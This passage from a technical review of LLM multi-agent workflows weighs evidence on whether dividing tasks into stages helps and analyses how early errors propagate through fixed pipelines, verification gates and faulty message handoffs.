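They conclude that a single conversation matches or slightly exceeds separate agents. That is fair for OneFlow, whose average rose by 0.4 points, but less so for AFlow, whose average fell by 1.2. On HotpotQA, AFlow lost 3.7 points, far more than the variation between runs, and scored below the 71.1 that GPT-4o mini got when asked the questions directly. OneFlow's tie on HotpotQA may mean little. Both versions used exactly the same number of tokens, so the workflow probably made only one call, which would leave nothing to merge.

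Across the six benchmarks, using a single conversation cut the cost of AFlow's workflows by about 35% and of OneFlow's by about 20%. Xu and colleagues calculated these savings from the final conversations, assuming a perfect cache, because they couldn't control the cache behind OpenAI's interface. They measured speed on HumanEval with Qwen-3 8B, an open model. Switching to a single conversation raised AFlow's score from 86.8% to 90.5% and hardly changed its average time per problem, which went from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds. OneFlow's score rose from 87.0% to 87.4%, but its time increased from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds. Most of the time was probably spent writing the responses, which a cache of earlier input does little to speed up.

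The experiment tests whether the stages need separate contexts. Code still decided which instruction came next, so the "single agent" was following the same workflow. Even if the two versions had performed identically, this wouldn't show that dividing a task into stages is useless. Testing that would require comparing a workflow with a model working without one.

### Restricted contexts and mixed backbones

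The proposition assumes that every agent receives the shared history, but many pipelines deliberately give an agent only part of it. The Eiffel Tower summarizer never receives the travel guide or the page about Las Vegas, and ChatDev passes only the agreed solution from one phase to the next. If vᵢ(h) is the part of the history that agent i receives, a separate call samples from b(· | pᵢ, vᵢ(h)), while the single conversation samples from b(· | pᵢ, h). These distributions generally differ, so the induction fails at that step. A program could hide the rest of the history before each call, but it would then be making separate calls again.

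Another example is a workflow that asks several agents the same question independently and takes the most common answer, which works best if they make different mistakes. In a single conversation, the second agent would read the first one's answer before giving its own. MASS found a parallel workflow of this type for MATH, so the proposition doesn't apply to that workflow. Restricting what agents see can also do harm when a later stage needs something an earlier one left out.

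The proposition also does not cover workflows with more than one backbone model, since one model generally cannot reproduce another's outputs and different models cannot share a KV cache. In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues had AFlow design workflows that used both GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Compared with the best workflow that used only one of these models, the mixed workflow scored 0.4 points higher on HotpotQA and 0.1 higher on MATH, tied on GSM8K, and scored lower on the other three benchmarks, including HumanEval, where it scored 87.0% against 92.1% for GPT-4o mini alone.

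Qi, Ma and colleagues write that agents with different capabilities consistently improve multi-agent systems. The pilot by Xu and colleagues contradicts this if the claim is that any mixture of models will help, although they caution that AFlow, the automatic search that produced their mixed workflows, may not have found good ones. AFlow's instructions also required it to give both models a meaningful role, whether or not the task benefited. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* found a clear benefit, but its method gave each stage the model that a language model judged best at that stage's work.

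## Whether dividing a task into stages improves results

Xu and colleagues' experiment left open whether the steps of a workflow are useful in themselves. Since 2024, several research groups have compared models with and without workflows, and their results range from large gains to large losses.

### Possible sources of improvement

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual case for dividing work, which is that specialized agents can each have suitable prompts and models, several agents can work in parallel, and a second agent can check the first. A workflow may also do better simply because its extra calls use more computation. If the Eiffel Tower pipeline beats a single call only because it generates four times as much text, its designer could drop the stages and have one model reason for longer.

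Each possible source of improvement needs its own comparison:

| Possible source | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Smaller subtasks | One call with all the instructions, against several calls with one instruction each, using the same visible text and the same number of tokens |
| Cleaner context | The same stages with and without the full history |
| Parallel work | The same subtasks run one after another and all at once, under the same time limit |
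| Independent checking | A workflow with a checker, against one that spends the checker's tokens on another attempt |
| More computation | The workflow, against a single agent that may use as many tokens |

Published experiments rarely change only one of these at a time.

### Fixed stages in software repair

The best-known success for fixed stages came in repairing software. In 2024 most research systems for this gave a model some tools and let it choose every action. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, used a fixed sequence instead:

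1. **Localization.** The model reads the bug report and a list of the project's files, and picks suspicious files. It then reads only the headers of the classes and functions in those files, picks some, reads their full code, and chooses where to edit.
2. **Repair.** The model writes small edits. It does this ten times for each of four sets of locations, which gives 40 candidate patches.
3. **Validation.** The model writes a test meant to reproduce the bug. Ordinary code runs this test and the project's existing tests, discards the patches that do worst, and submits the most common of the rest.

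With GPT-4o, Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, at an average cost of $0.70 per bug. That was the best result for an open-source system. AutoCodeRover-v2, an agent that used the same model, fixed 92, and SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 69 at $1.62 per bug. Some commercial systems fixed more, up to 129.

The localization steps give the model a cleaner context, since it never has to read the whole project. But the 40 patches are extra sampling, which an agent could do too, so a fair test would give SWE-agent 40 attempts and the same method of choosing among them. That method was also imperfect. In 213 cases the model wrote a test that seemed to reproduce the bug, but the developers' own fix passed only 94 of those tests.

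*PatchPilot* (2025) objects that Agentless cannot go back and refine its work when every patch fails validation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a reasoning model, still uses Agentless's three stages but simplifies localization so that the model can put more of its reasoning into the repair.

### Pipelines and single agents with equal budgets

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled for computation by giving a single agent and several multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens, the intermediate reasoning a model generates before it answers. The questions required several linked facts. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into ordered steps, workers carry out the steps in turn, each with an equal share of the token limit, and an aggregator writes the answer.

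They also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context, and M = g(C) the messages that agents pass on. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The proof is short. Anyone who has C can produce M from it and then do whatever a reader of M would have done, so the best possible reader of C makes no more errors than the best possible reader of M.

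The inequality is correct, but it is of little use for predicting how real models perform, because they are not the best possible readers. A model's own reasoning is also computed from its context and so adds no information about the answer, yet models often answer better after reasoning. Tran and Kiela partly accept this point, predicting that a pipeline can do better when a model makes poor use of its context.

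The experiment, which covered four models and two sets of questions, is more informative than the theorem. With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the sequential pipeline 37.9%. At 10,000 tokens, they averaged 42.6% and 38.7%. The pipeline did better at 100 tokens, by 36.4% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because neither system can reason usefully in so little text.

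The other designs suggest that the loss comes mainly from dividing the question, not from having several agents. At 10,000 tokens, three designs that gave every agent the whole question, such as a debate, scored between 42.0% and 42.3%, almost level with the single agent. The sequential pipeline and a design that worked on parts of the question in parallel (39.9%) scored lowest. On these questions, dividing the work in this way lowered the score by about three or four points.

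To test whether a cleaner context helps, Tran and Kiela corrupted the input to one of the models, Qwen3-30B. With 30% of the tokens replaced by random ones, the single agent still did better than the pipeline, but at 70% the pipeline was clearly better. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. The page about the Las Vegas replica is this kind of irrelevant text, so the result counts against one of the more intuitive reasons for having a validator. Separate contexts are easier to justify when the material is too long for a single window. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) cites improvements from dividing such material among agents.

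Even where the single agent was better on average, the pipeline got some questions right that the single agent got wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent alone was right on 124 of 1,175 questions and the pipeline alone on 72. The pipeline's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to a correct answer the single agent missed and sometimes to a wrong one. Tran and Kiela tested only text questions without tools, so their results may not apply to tasks such as searching the web.

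### Six multi-agent systems and one controller

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, made a broader comparison. They rebuilt six published multi-agent systems on common software and compared them with a single agent, a controller that can call tools and a search helper. Every system used GPT-4.1 and answered the same 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks, three times over. The figures are averages over the three runs, and the last two columns compare each system with the single agent, in percentage points:

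| System | Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | Answers under many varied prompts, then merges the answers | 79.70% | 30,037 | BBH, +16.3 | AIME, −12.2 |
| Single agent | One controller | 76.65% | 23,713 | | |
| ChatEval | Three experts speak in turn, twice | 74.94% | 103,023 | IFEval, +22.3 | AIME, −44.5 |
| LLM-Debate | Two agents debate | 74.69% | 32,987 | HumanEval, +9.7 | AIME, −21.1 |
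| Jarvis | Plans subtasks and gives each to an executor | 69.32% | 8,654 | MBPP, +6.6 | BBH, −25.3 |
| CAMEL | One agent instructs, another carries out | 68.59% | 7,725 | MBPP, +6.0 | MMLU-Pro, −25.8 |
| AutoGen | One agent answers, another criticizes | 67.89% | 11,635 | MBPP, +5.3 | AIME, −31.1 |

BBH is a mixed set of reasoning problems, AIME is competition mathematics, and MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and HumanEval and MBPP are programming exercises. AIME had only 30 problems, so its percentages are the least reliable.

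Five of the six systems trailed the single agent in every run. The sixth, EvoAgent, beat it each time by about three points, and roughly two-thirds of its extra correct answers came from BBH. But EvoAgent does not divide the task. It starts with three prompts, has a model combine and alter them into 13 more, and tries the whole question with each. It then merges the answers of five candidates, chosen mainly for their agreement with the others. Its lead is therefore evidence for making several attempts, not for dividing the task into stages. EvoAgent also isn't a static workflow, because it writes new prompts for every question.

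Of the other systems, only Jarvis clearly splits a question into subtasks. Its four stages (planning, choosing executors, executing and responding) are fixed, but the subtasks depend on the question. ChatEval, LLM-Debate and AutoGen are static in Yue and colleagues' sense, but their agents mostly discuss or criticize complete answers. The results are therefore better evidence about adding agents than about dividing work.

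Differences in computation explain some of the results but not all. Fu and colleagues limited the number of steps in each run of the controller, but a workflow could run the controller several times or replace some runs with calls that use less computation. ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and was still less accurate. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used less than half as many, which may be one reason they did badly. On MBPP, however, all six systems beat the single agent, and AutoGen did so with less than a fifth of its tokens, so extra computation can't explain AutoGen's gain. All six did worse than the single agent on AIME, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

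Jarvis did much better on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require searching the web, reading files and working through several steps. In a single run, it answered 77 of 165 questions correctly (46.67%), compared with 62 (37.58%) for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. Such questions may divide more naturally into subtasks, but a difference of 15 questions in one run could be partly luck. The advantage also depended on the model. With Qwen3-32B, the single agent scored 30.91%, higher than Jarvis (26.06%) and the other five systems.

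Fu and colleagues also ran Claude Code on GAIA with GPT-4.1 as its model. It created agents as it worked and answered 110 questions correctly. Its software, tools and limits differed from those of the other systems, so the comparison doesn't show that its dynamic structure was responsible for the score.

### How later stages can spoil a correct answer

One ChatEval run on GSM8K shows how extra agents can make results worse. A "Math Expert" answers first. A "Logic Expert" and a "Critical Thinking Expert" then respond, the three repeat the round, and a final agent extracts the answer. Fu and colleagues compared the first expert's answer with the final one in the 371 cases where the first contained a number that their software could read:

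| First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (350) | 314 | 36 |
| Wrong (21) | 6 | 15 |

The first call was right 94.3% of the time and the whole workflow 86.3%, so stopping after the first call would have been more accurate and used fewer calls.

In one of the six repairs, a question about two workers' wages, the first answer was −10. Later experts noticed that it came from confusing a starting wage with a current one, and the final answer, 20, was correct. In one of the 36 losses, someone has 3 apples, 5 bananas and 6 oranges and eats two pieces of fruit. The first expert answered 12, and later responses, including the last expert's, also gave 12, but the final output was 10, so the error arose at the last handoff rather than during the discussion.

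These figures also show when a later stage is worth having. Suppose the first answer is right with probability p, and later stages repair a share r of wrong answers and spoil a share d of right ones. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p)r − pd

Here r is 6/21, or 28.6%, and d is 36/350, or 10.3%, which gives a loss of 8.1 percentage points. With the same r and d, the later stages would help only if the first answer were right less than about 74% of the time. In practice, both rates would change with the difficulty of the questions. But the formula shows why a checker that helps a weak agent can harm a strong one. When most first answers are already correct, the checker has few errors to repair and more chances to introduce new ones.

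### Tasks that divide well and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied how the effect of extra agents depends on the task. In the revised version of the paper, they ran 260 configurations, combining nine models, five architectures and six benchmarks, with one model missing from two of the benchmarks. All the tasks involved repeated use of tools. The five architectures were:

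- **Single agent:** one model works in a loop.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Decentralized:** three agents debate for three rounds.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator model divides the task among three agents and reviews their work, for up to five rounds.
- **Hybrid:** a centralized team whose agents can also talk to one another.

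The independent and decentralized teams are static workflows by Yue and colleagues' definition, because their connections and rounds are fixed in advance. The centralized and hybrid teams are borderline, because their possible connections are fixed but a model decides what the subtasks are. None of the teams is a pipeline like the Eiffel Tower example, in which each stage does a different, predefined job.

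The largest gain came on Finance Agent, whose questions require research into companies. The average score rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for a centralized team, a relative increase of 80.8%. One agent could study regulation and news while another studied the company's official filings and a third studied its operations. The decentralized team reached 60.9%, so a fixed structure produced most of the gain.

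The largest loss came on PlanCraft, where an agent has to craft objects in Minecraft. A single agent scored 56.8% and an independent team 17.0%, a relative fall of 70.0%. All four kinds of team did worse than the single agent, by at least 39% in relative terms. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe took a single step and every agent could already see the inventory.

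Differences on the other four benchmarks were mostly smaller, and the average effect across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%. Kim and colleagues allowed a single agent 10 steps and the three agents of a centralized team up to 45 in total, although they describe the budgets as matched. Some of the gain on Finance Agent may therefore come from the extra steps rather than from the division of labor.

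Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict performance. Leaving aside their measures of coordination, the part that depends on the number of agents n is

(0.040 − 0.236P) × log(1 + n)

where P is the single agent's score. All the variables are standardized, so P is measured in standard deviations from the mean. The expression becomes negative when P exceeds 0.040/0.236, or 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Above that level, the equation predicts that adding agents lowers performance.

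The 45% figure is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone would put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the mean to 0.7 above it. The coefficient that expresses this "capability saturation" is −0.236, and it is no longer significant (p = 0.105) after correction for the similarity of results within a benchmark. Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding because the coefficient for the single agent's score remains significant after the same correction, but that coefficient only shows that teams do better on tasks that single agents also find easier. Workbench, a set of office tasks, is one exception to the threshold, with a single agent scoring 62.9% and a decentralized team 66.4%.

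The full equation accounts for only about 37% of the variation in scores among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler equation, using just the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, has an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add almost nothing to the prediction.

It does better at choosing an architecture, picking the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. But when Kim and colleagues tried it on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it wrongly recommended the hybrid team for all three.

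Kim and colleagues put error amplification at 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones, compared with 1 for a single agent. These figures are estimates, from the tokens in execution traces, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not of how many more wrong answers the teams gave. On average, independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of only 1.18. In the fitted equation, error amplification has no significant effect of its own on performance (p = 0.658). The gap between 17.2 and 4.4 is some evidence that a central review limits the spread of errors, but much weaker evidence than its size suggests.

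### Whether stronger models gain less

If an agent that already does well has little to gain from extra stages, the benefit of a workflow should shrink as models improve. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested this preregistered prediction and found that it failed on harder questions. The study ran each of five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) as a single agent, as a planner followed by an executor, and as a team of a planner, an actor and a rater that could request revisions. The planner and executor form a static two-stage workflow whose second stage is open-ended.

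On the easier questions in GAIA, the gap between the best and worst design shrank as expected, from 25 percentage points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It did not shrink on the harder questions, where the three-role team beat the single agent by 19 points with Haiku, 22 with Sonnet and 28 with Opus (from 56% to 84%). The same team gained 6 points with Gemini and 2 with GPT-5.5, but neither gain was clearly different from zero. With the planner and executor, however, Gemini gained about 17 points and reached 86.0%, the highest score on the harder questions.

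The results for the Claude models exclude runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the gain for Opus falls from 28 points to 14. A bigger problem is that the single agent had different tools, including a web browser that it had to operate step by step, while the others had a search tool. On the harder questions, it made 22 tool calls per attempt, against 9 for the three-role team and 6 for the planner and executor. Some of the difference could come from the browser. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which probably made a separate planning stage more useful than usual.

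Other evidence on newer models is mixed. Tran and Kiela compared several versions of Gemini without a limit on thinking. Both the single agent and the pipeline improved with newer versions, but the pipeline never gained a consistent lead. When Kim and colleagues tested newer models on a web research benchmark, the best team beat a single agent by 3 points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 points with each of the two Gemini 3 models. *RoadmapBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same in two programming frameworks, while weaker models' scores differed by 3 to 10 points between frameworks, but that comparison doesn't involve dividing a task into stages.

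Very weak models may also gain little, because a stage only helps if the model can do that stage's work. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that more elaborate structures gave GPT-5-nano no benefit, although its agents exchanged messages and used tokens. In Starace's study, Haiku scored 22.6% on the easier questions as a planner and executor, 23 points below its best design.

A well-designed structure can nonetheless improve results more than a better model does. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote programs to guide the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. With the best program, its average score rose from 0.488 to 0.912, and a design based on human ideas reached 0.939. The full GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 without help. These programs don't necessarily divide the work into stages, and the comparison doesn't show how much GPT-5.4 would have gained from the same help.

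Whether stages help seems to depend more on how difficult the task is for the model than on the model's strength alone. That would explain why Opus gained almost nothing from them on GAIA's easier questions and a good deal on the harder ones. It would also mean that better models make stages unnecessary for today's tasks, but that stages could still help with harder ones. The 45% threshold is a poor guide to when stages stop helping, since Opus benefited from them on the harder questions despite already scoring 56% alone.

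## How an early error travels through fixed stages

Extra stages can help with hard tasks, but each one can also introduce an error, and in a fixed pipeline the later stages build on whatever they receive. An early error does less damage if something later in the pipeline detects and repairs it.

### The reliability of a chain

Suppose each stage makes an error with probability ε, independently of the others, and the final answer is right only if every stage is right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the resulting rule for a chain of N steps:

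P(success) = (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ e^(−εN)

If each stage is right 95% of the time, four stages succeed 81% of the time and ten stages 60%.

Now add a verification gate after every stage. If the gate catches a share c of the errors, and the workflow repairs a share r of those it catches, an error remains with probability ε(1 − cr), and

P(success) = (1 − ε(1 − cr))ᴺ

If a gate at each stage catches 75% of errors and 80% of those are repaired, the error rate per stage falls from 5% to 2%. A four-stage workflow then succeeds 92% of the time, and a ten-stage workflow 82%.

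This assumes that the gate never damages a correct output, which is optimistic. The last row of the table shows the effect of spoiling just 2% of them:

| Workflow | Four stages | Ten stages |
|---|---|---|
| No gates | 81% | 60% |
| Gates | 92% | 82% |
| Gates that also spoil 2% of correct outputs | 85% | 67% |

At about 3.2%, a gate creates as many errors as it repairs and is no longer worth having.

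The product rule also assumes that later stages never repair an error on their own. Let q be the probability that a stage corrects an error it inherits. Without gates, the probability aₜ that the work is correct after t stages is

aₜ = (1 − ε)aₜ₋₁ + q(1 − aₜ₋₁)

As the chain gets longer, this approaches q/(q + ε) instead of zero. If q is 20%, the limit is 80%, and ten stages succeed 81% of the time, almost as often as with the gates. A modest ability to repair inherited errors therefore makes a large difference in a long chain.

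### Correlated errors and unprompted repairs

Stage failures are probably not independent, because some tasks are hard at every stage and others are easy throughout. Suppose every stage always succeeds on the same half of the tasks and succeeds 90% of the time on the rest. Each stage is still 95% reliable on average, but a ten-stage workflow succeeds 67% of the time, rather than the 60% expected if failures were independent, because the failures are concentrated in the harder tasks.

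*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared the product rule with the actual performance of 19 models on simulated web services. The models attempted single subtasks, such as renewing an expired login, and chains of up to 20 subtasks. The rule was almost exactly right for chains of two, but for chains of 20 it predicted a success rate of 41.4%, and the models achieved 74.4%. Those figures leave out two simulated environments in which no model completed the full chain. In 169 of 219 failed runs, the agent left the services in the correct state and went wrong only in its final answer, and 167 of those 169 runs came from two environments.

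The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Of the 20 subtasks, the grader checked only the last one and the earlier results it depended on, and successful runs took a median of only 14 calls. Wan and colleagues suggest that this selective grading and correlated ability both contributed, but they don't separate the two. Each run also used a single agent with a continuous record of its work, which gives it a better chance of noticing its own mistake than a pipeline stage that receives only the previous stage's output.

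Some evidence suggests that later agents repair errors without being told where they are. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of three models answer questions on subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original prompt and all the earlier answers. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning claims without factual support. The average score fell from 0.422 for the first model to 0.272 for the third. They also followed individual claims from one answer to the next, and classed 35.2% as corrected and 7.3% as amplified.

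Some of this improvement came from the models deleting 11.4% of the claims, and factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. The main experiment seems to have used GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third every time, since each model's average score matches the score for its position. The third answer may therefore have been better partly because a different model wrote it. But a separate test of six orders suggests that revision helps. GPT-5.3's score improved from about 0.42 when it came first to 0.326 and 0.338 in the two orders where it came last.

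### How a false figure becomes harder to detect

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested a pipeline of four agents that imitated a financial research team. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios from those figures, a writer turned the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. Only the researcher saw the filings, so the later agents could not go back to the source.

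In one example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates that costs rose 8.3%. The writer blames supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the report because its numbers and explanation agree.

To measure how often this happens, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures in the researcher's output across 140 questions. They moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They then tried to detect the false figures in the output of each stage, using two methods. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without any sources, and ordinary code compared the numbers with reference answers:

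| Output examined | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by code |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Detection dropped most when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. A wrong dollar amount is easy to compare with a filing, but checking a wrong growth rate means working out which figures produced it. Detection changed little at the reviewer's stage, where the text changed least.

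Some of the decline in detection rates may simply be due to the writer leaving false figures out of the report, where nobody can then find them. The rates don't seem to allow for this. Leaving out a false figure is a kind of repair, even if no agent intended it. In a later experiment with no checks, 39.3% of the false figures didn't reach the final report.

### Gates at every handoff and a check at the end

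In that later experiment, Singh and Pawar ran three versions of the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no checks, the second ran a check after the reviewer had finished, and the third had a gate at every handoff that marked false figures and passed corrections to the next agent.

| Result | No check | Final check | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
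| Reports without a planted false figure | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Consistency score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a pipeline verifies at all. But the experiment doesn't isolate timing, because the gates could correct errors while the final check could only report them. The final check couldn't change how many false figures the finished report contained, so the 2.3-point difference from having no check must be chance. A fair comparison would let the final check send the report back with the same corrections.

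The version with a final check scored 0.28 higher on consistency than the version with no check, although the final check didn't alter the reports, so a difference of that size can arise by chance. The gated version scored 0.51 below the version with a final check but only 0.23 below the one with no check. Because the second gap is smaller than the chance difference, it isn't clear that the gates made the reports less consistent.

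The gates also had the advantage of reference answers to check numbers against. Few real pipelines could provide these, because a company that already had the answers would hardly need the researcher. A more realistic gate might look up each figure in the filing again, or ask a model whether the figure seems plausible. Singh and Pawar tested the plausibility check with five models, which caught between 51.4% and 87.0% of the false figures in the researcher's output. They don't report how many correct figures the models flagged, so such a gate might do more harm than good.

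Their results also show that the errors of gates can be correlated. The gate after the researcher caught 75.4% of the false figures, the one after the analyst 51.7%, and the one after the writer 10.7%. Singh and Pawar multiply the three miss rates to predict how many figures survive:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

They attribute the gap between this prediction and the actual 16.2% to rounding and changes of format. But the three gates together caught only 76.9% of the figures, so 23.1% escaped all three, more than twice the share the formula predicts. The later gates mostly flagged figures that the first had already caught. Adding more gates of the same kind would therefore help much less than multiplying their miss rates suggests.

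The gates also failed to repair some of the errors they caught. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught a false figure, the false figure disappeared but the correct one did not replace it. If a missing figure counts as a failure, the gates repaired about 67% of the errors they caught. With these rates, the formula for gates gives a ten-stage pipeline a 78% chance of success, compared with 82% in the earlier example.

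Singh and Pawar did not test a fixed handoff format that passes each figure on with its source. Such a format might keep errors easy to check without gates, and MetaGPT's documents are an early step toward it.

### What later stages can see

In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, the stages ran in a fixed order and the later agents could not read the filings, so either constraint could have caused errors to persist. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, separated these possible causes by keeping the order fixed and changing only what the later stages could read. They also followed individual errors to the final answer, which Kim and colleagues did not do when they estimated error amplification.

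The pipeline solved arithmetic word problems in four stages, which extracted the relevant facts, set up the calculation, carried it out and formatted the answer. Normally each later stage received only the previous stage's output. The researchers corrupted the extraction stage's output with a false intermediate step and a wrong final answer. They also gave the original problem to 0, 1, 2 or all 3 of the later stages, starting with the one that received the corrupted output.

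Let A(fault, k) be the accuracy with the fault when k later stages can see the problem, and A(clean, k) the accuracy of the same pipeline without the fault. Retention is the ratio

R(k) = A(fault, k) / A(clean, k)

A retention of 1 means that the fault did no harm. The table gives results for the four models, with arrows from k = 0 to k = 3:

| Model | One direct call | Pipeline without the fault | Retention with the fault |
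|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 56.7% → 86.7% | 0.368 → 0.692 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% | 69.2% → 80.8% | 0.289 → 0.711 |
| Phi-4 | 77.5% | 83.3% → 82.5% | 0.230 → 0.707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 20.0% → 38.3% | 0.667 → 0.957 |

Most of the benefit came from showing the problem to only the stage that received the corrupted message. With Qwen3-14B, this raised accuracy under the fault from 21% to 53% and added about 60 tokens to the roughly 900 used per problem. Also showing the problem to the other two stages raised accuracy only to 60%.

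A longer prompt might help regardless of its content, so Bu and colleagues also replaced words in the problem with blanks. With every word blanked, Qwen3-14B's accuracy under the fault was 0.221 times that of the fault-free pipeline with the full problem. The ratio rose steadily as more words became visible and reached 0.692 with the whole text. The other three models showed much the same pattern, so the later stages were using the content of the problem.

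Giving the later stages every earlier output as well as the problem did not help them recover, and with Llama it made them slightly worse. This is probably because the earlier outputs included the corrupted message.

Bu and colleagues also added an inspector, an agent that checks the other agents' work. Accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher when the inspector could see the problem than when it could not. An inspector that could not see the problem didn't change any results with the two Qwen models. When there was no fault to find, it lowered accuracy by 19 points with Phi-4 and 13 with Llama. An inspector that reads only the handoff can therefore be useless or harmful. This is consistent with Singh and Pawar's finding that their reviewer did not make false figures easier to detect.

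Even when nothing went wrong, the pipeline with the problem hidden from its later stages did worse than one direct call on three of the four models, by 12.5 to 31.7 points. On Phi-4 it did 5.8 points better, a difference that could be chance. When every stage could see the problem, the pipeline was roughly level with a direct call on all models but Llama. A three-stage version, which separated understanding, solving and answering, was also about level with a direct call, even with the problem hidden from its later stages. The recovery may therefore amount to little more than solving the problem again, which a single call would do with less computation.

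Recovery was also incomplete. Phi-4's accuracy was 24 points higher when the later stages received meaningless text of the same length instead of the corrupted message, so the false answer still misled the model even though it could see the problem. With Qwen3-14B, the same substitution lowered accuracy by 19 points, which suggests that this model got something useful from the corrupted message.

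These results come from small open models with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and a model that reasons might question a false premise more often. All the main comparisons used the same 120 arithmetic problems and one crude type of fault. The Llama pipeline was already so inaccurate that the fault had no detectable effect, so we can learn little about faults from it. The strict setting, where each agent sees only the previous stage's output, is also something of a worst case, because AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev all give agents more than that, as Bu and colleagues point out.

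### A second path for the evidence

Messages between stages can also arrive late, incomplete or not at all. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, introduced faults like these into three workflows built with AutoGen, using three models and 100 tasks that included web browsing, programming and office work. In the sequential workflow, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to an agent that makes the final decision. The flat workflow is the same except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the final agent. In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor instructs the worker, checks the evidence and makes the final decision.

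With faults, the flat workflow succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential workflow and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. The difference comes from the flat workflow's extra connection, not from flexible control flow, since all three are static by Yue and colleagues' definition. When the evidence failed to reach the verifier, the flat workflow's success rate was 66.5 percentage points above that of the sequential one, but the gap was at most half a point when the request to the worker was lost, because there was no evidence yet for the extra connection to carry.

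The 53.0% figure depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment affected the evidence on its way from the worker, where the extra connection helps, and the researchers left that connection undamaged. When they corrupted the evidence on every path in a small follow-up test, the flat workflow failed in all 18 runs. The other two workflows scored very low partly because some tasks counted as failures if the required evidence hadn't arrived, even when the answer was correct.

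The topology mattered much more than the model. On the 1,408 faulted cases that every configuration attempted, switching to the flat workflow turned 19.3% to 27.0% of failures into successes, while switching models did so for only 0.2% to 4.5%.

A second path is less useful against faults that nobody notices. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the workflow neither rejects the message nor stops. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent. The share was 76.2% when part of the evidence was missing and 26.3% when its content was altered, but zero when the evidence never arrived. In one run, the verifier received a message missing three required fields and accepted it because the rest was readable.

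Ordinary code could have caught that omission. *Maat* (2026) proposes deterministic checks at handoffs, including one for missing required fields. Such a check would not detect a field that was present but wrong, such as the false figures in Singh and Pawar's reports.

### Which harms come from the fixed order

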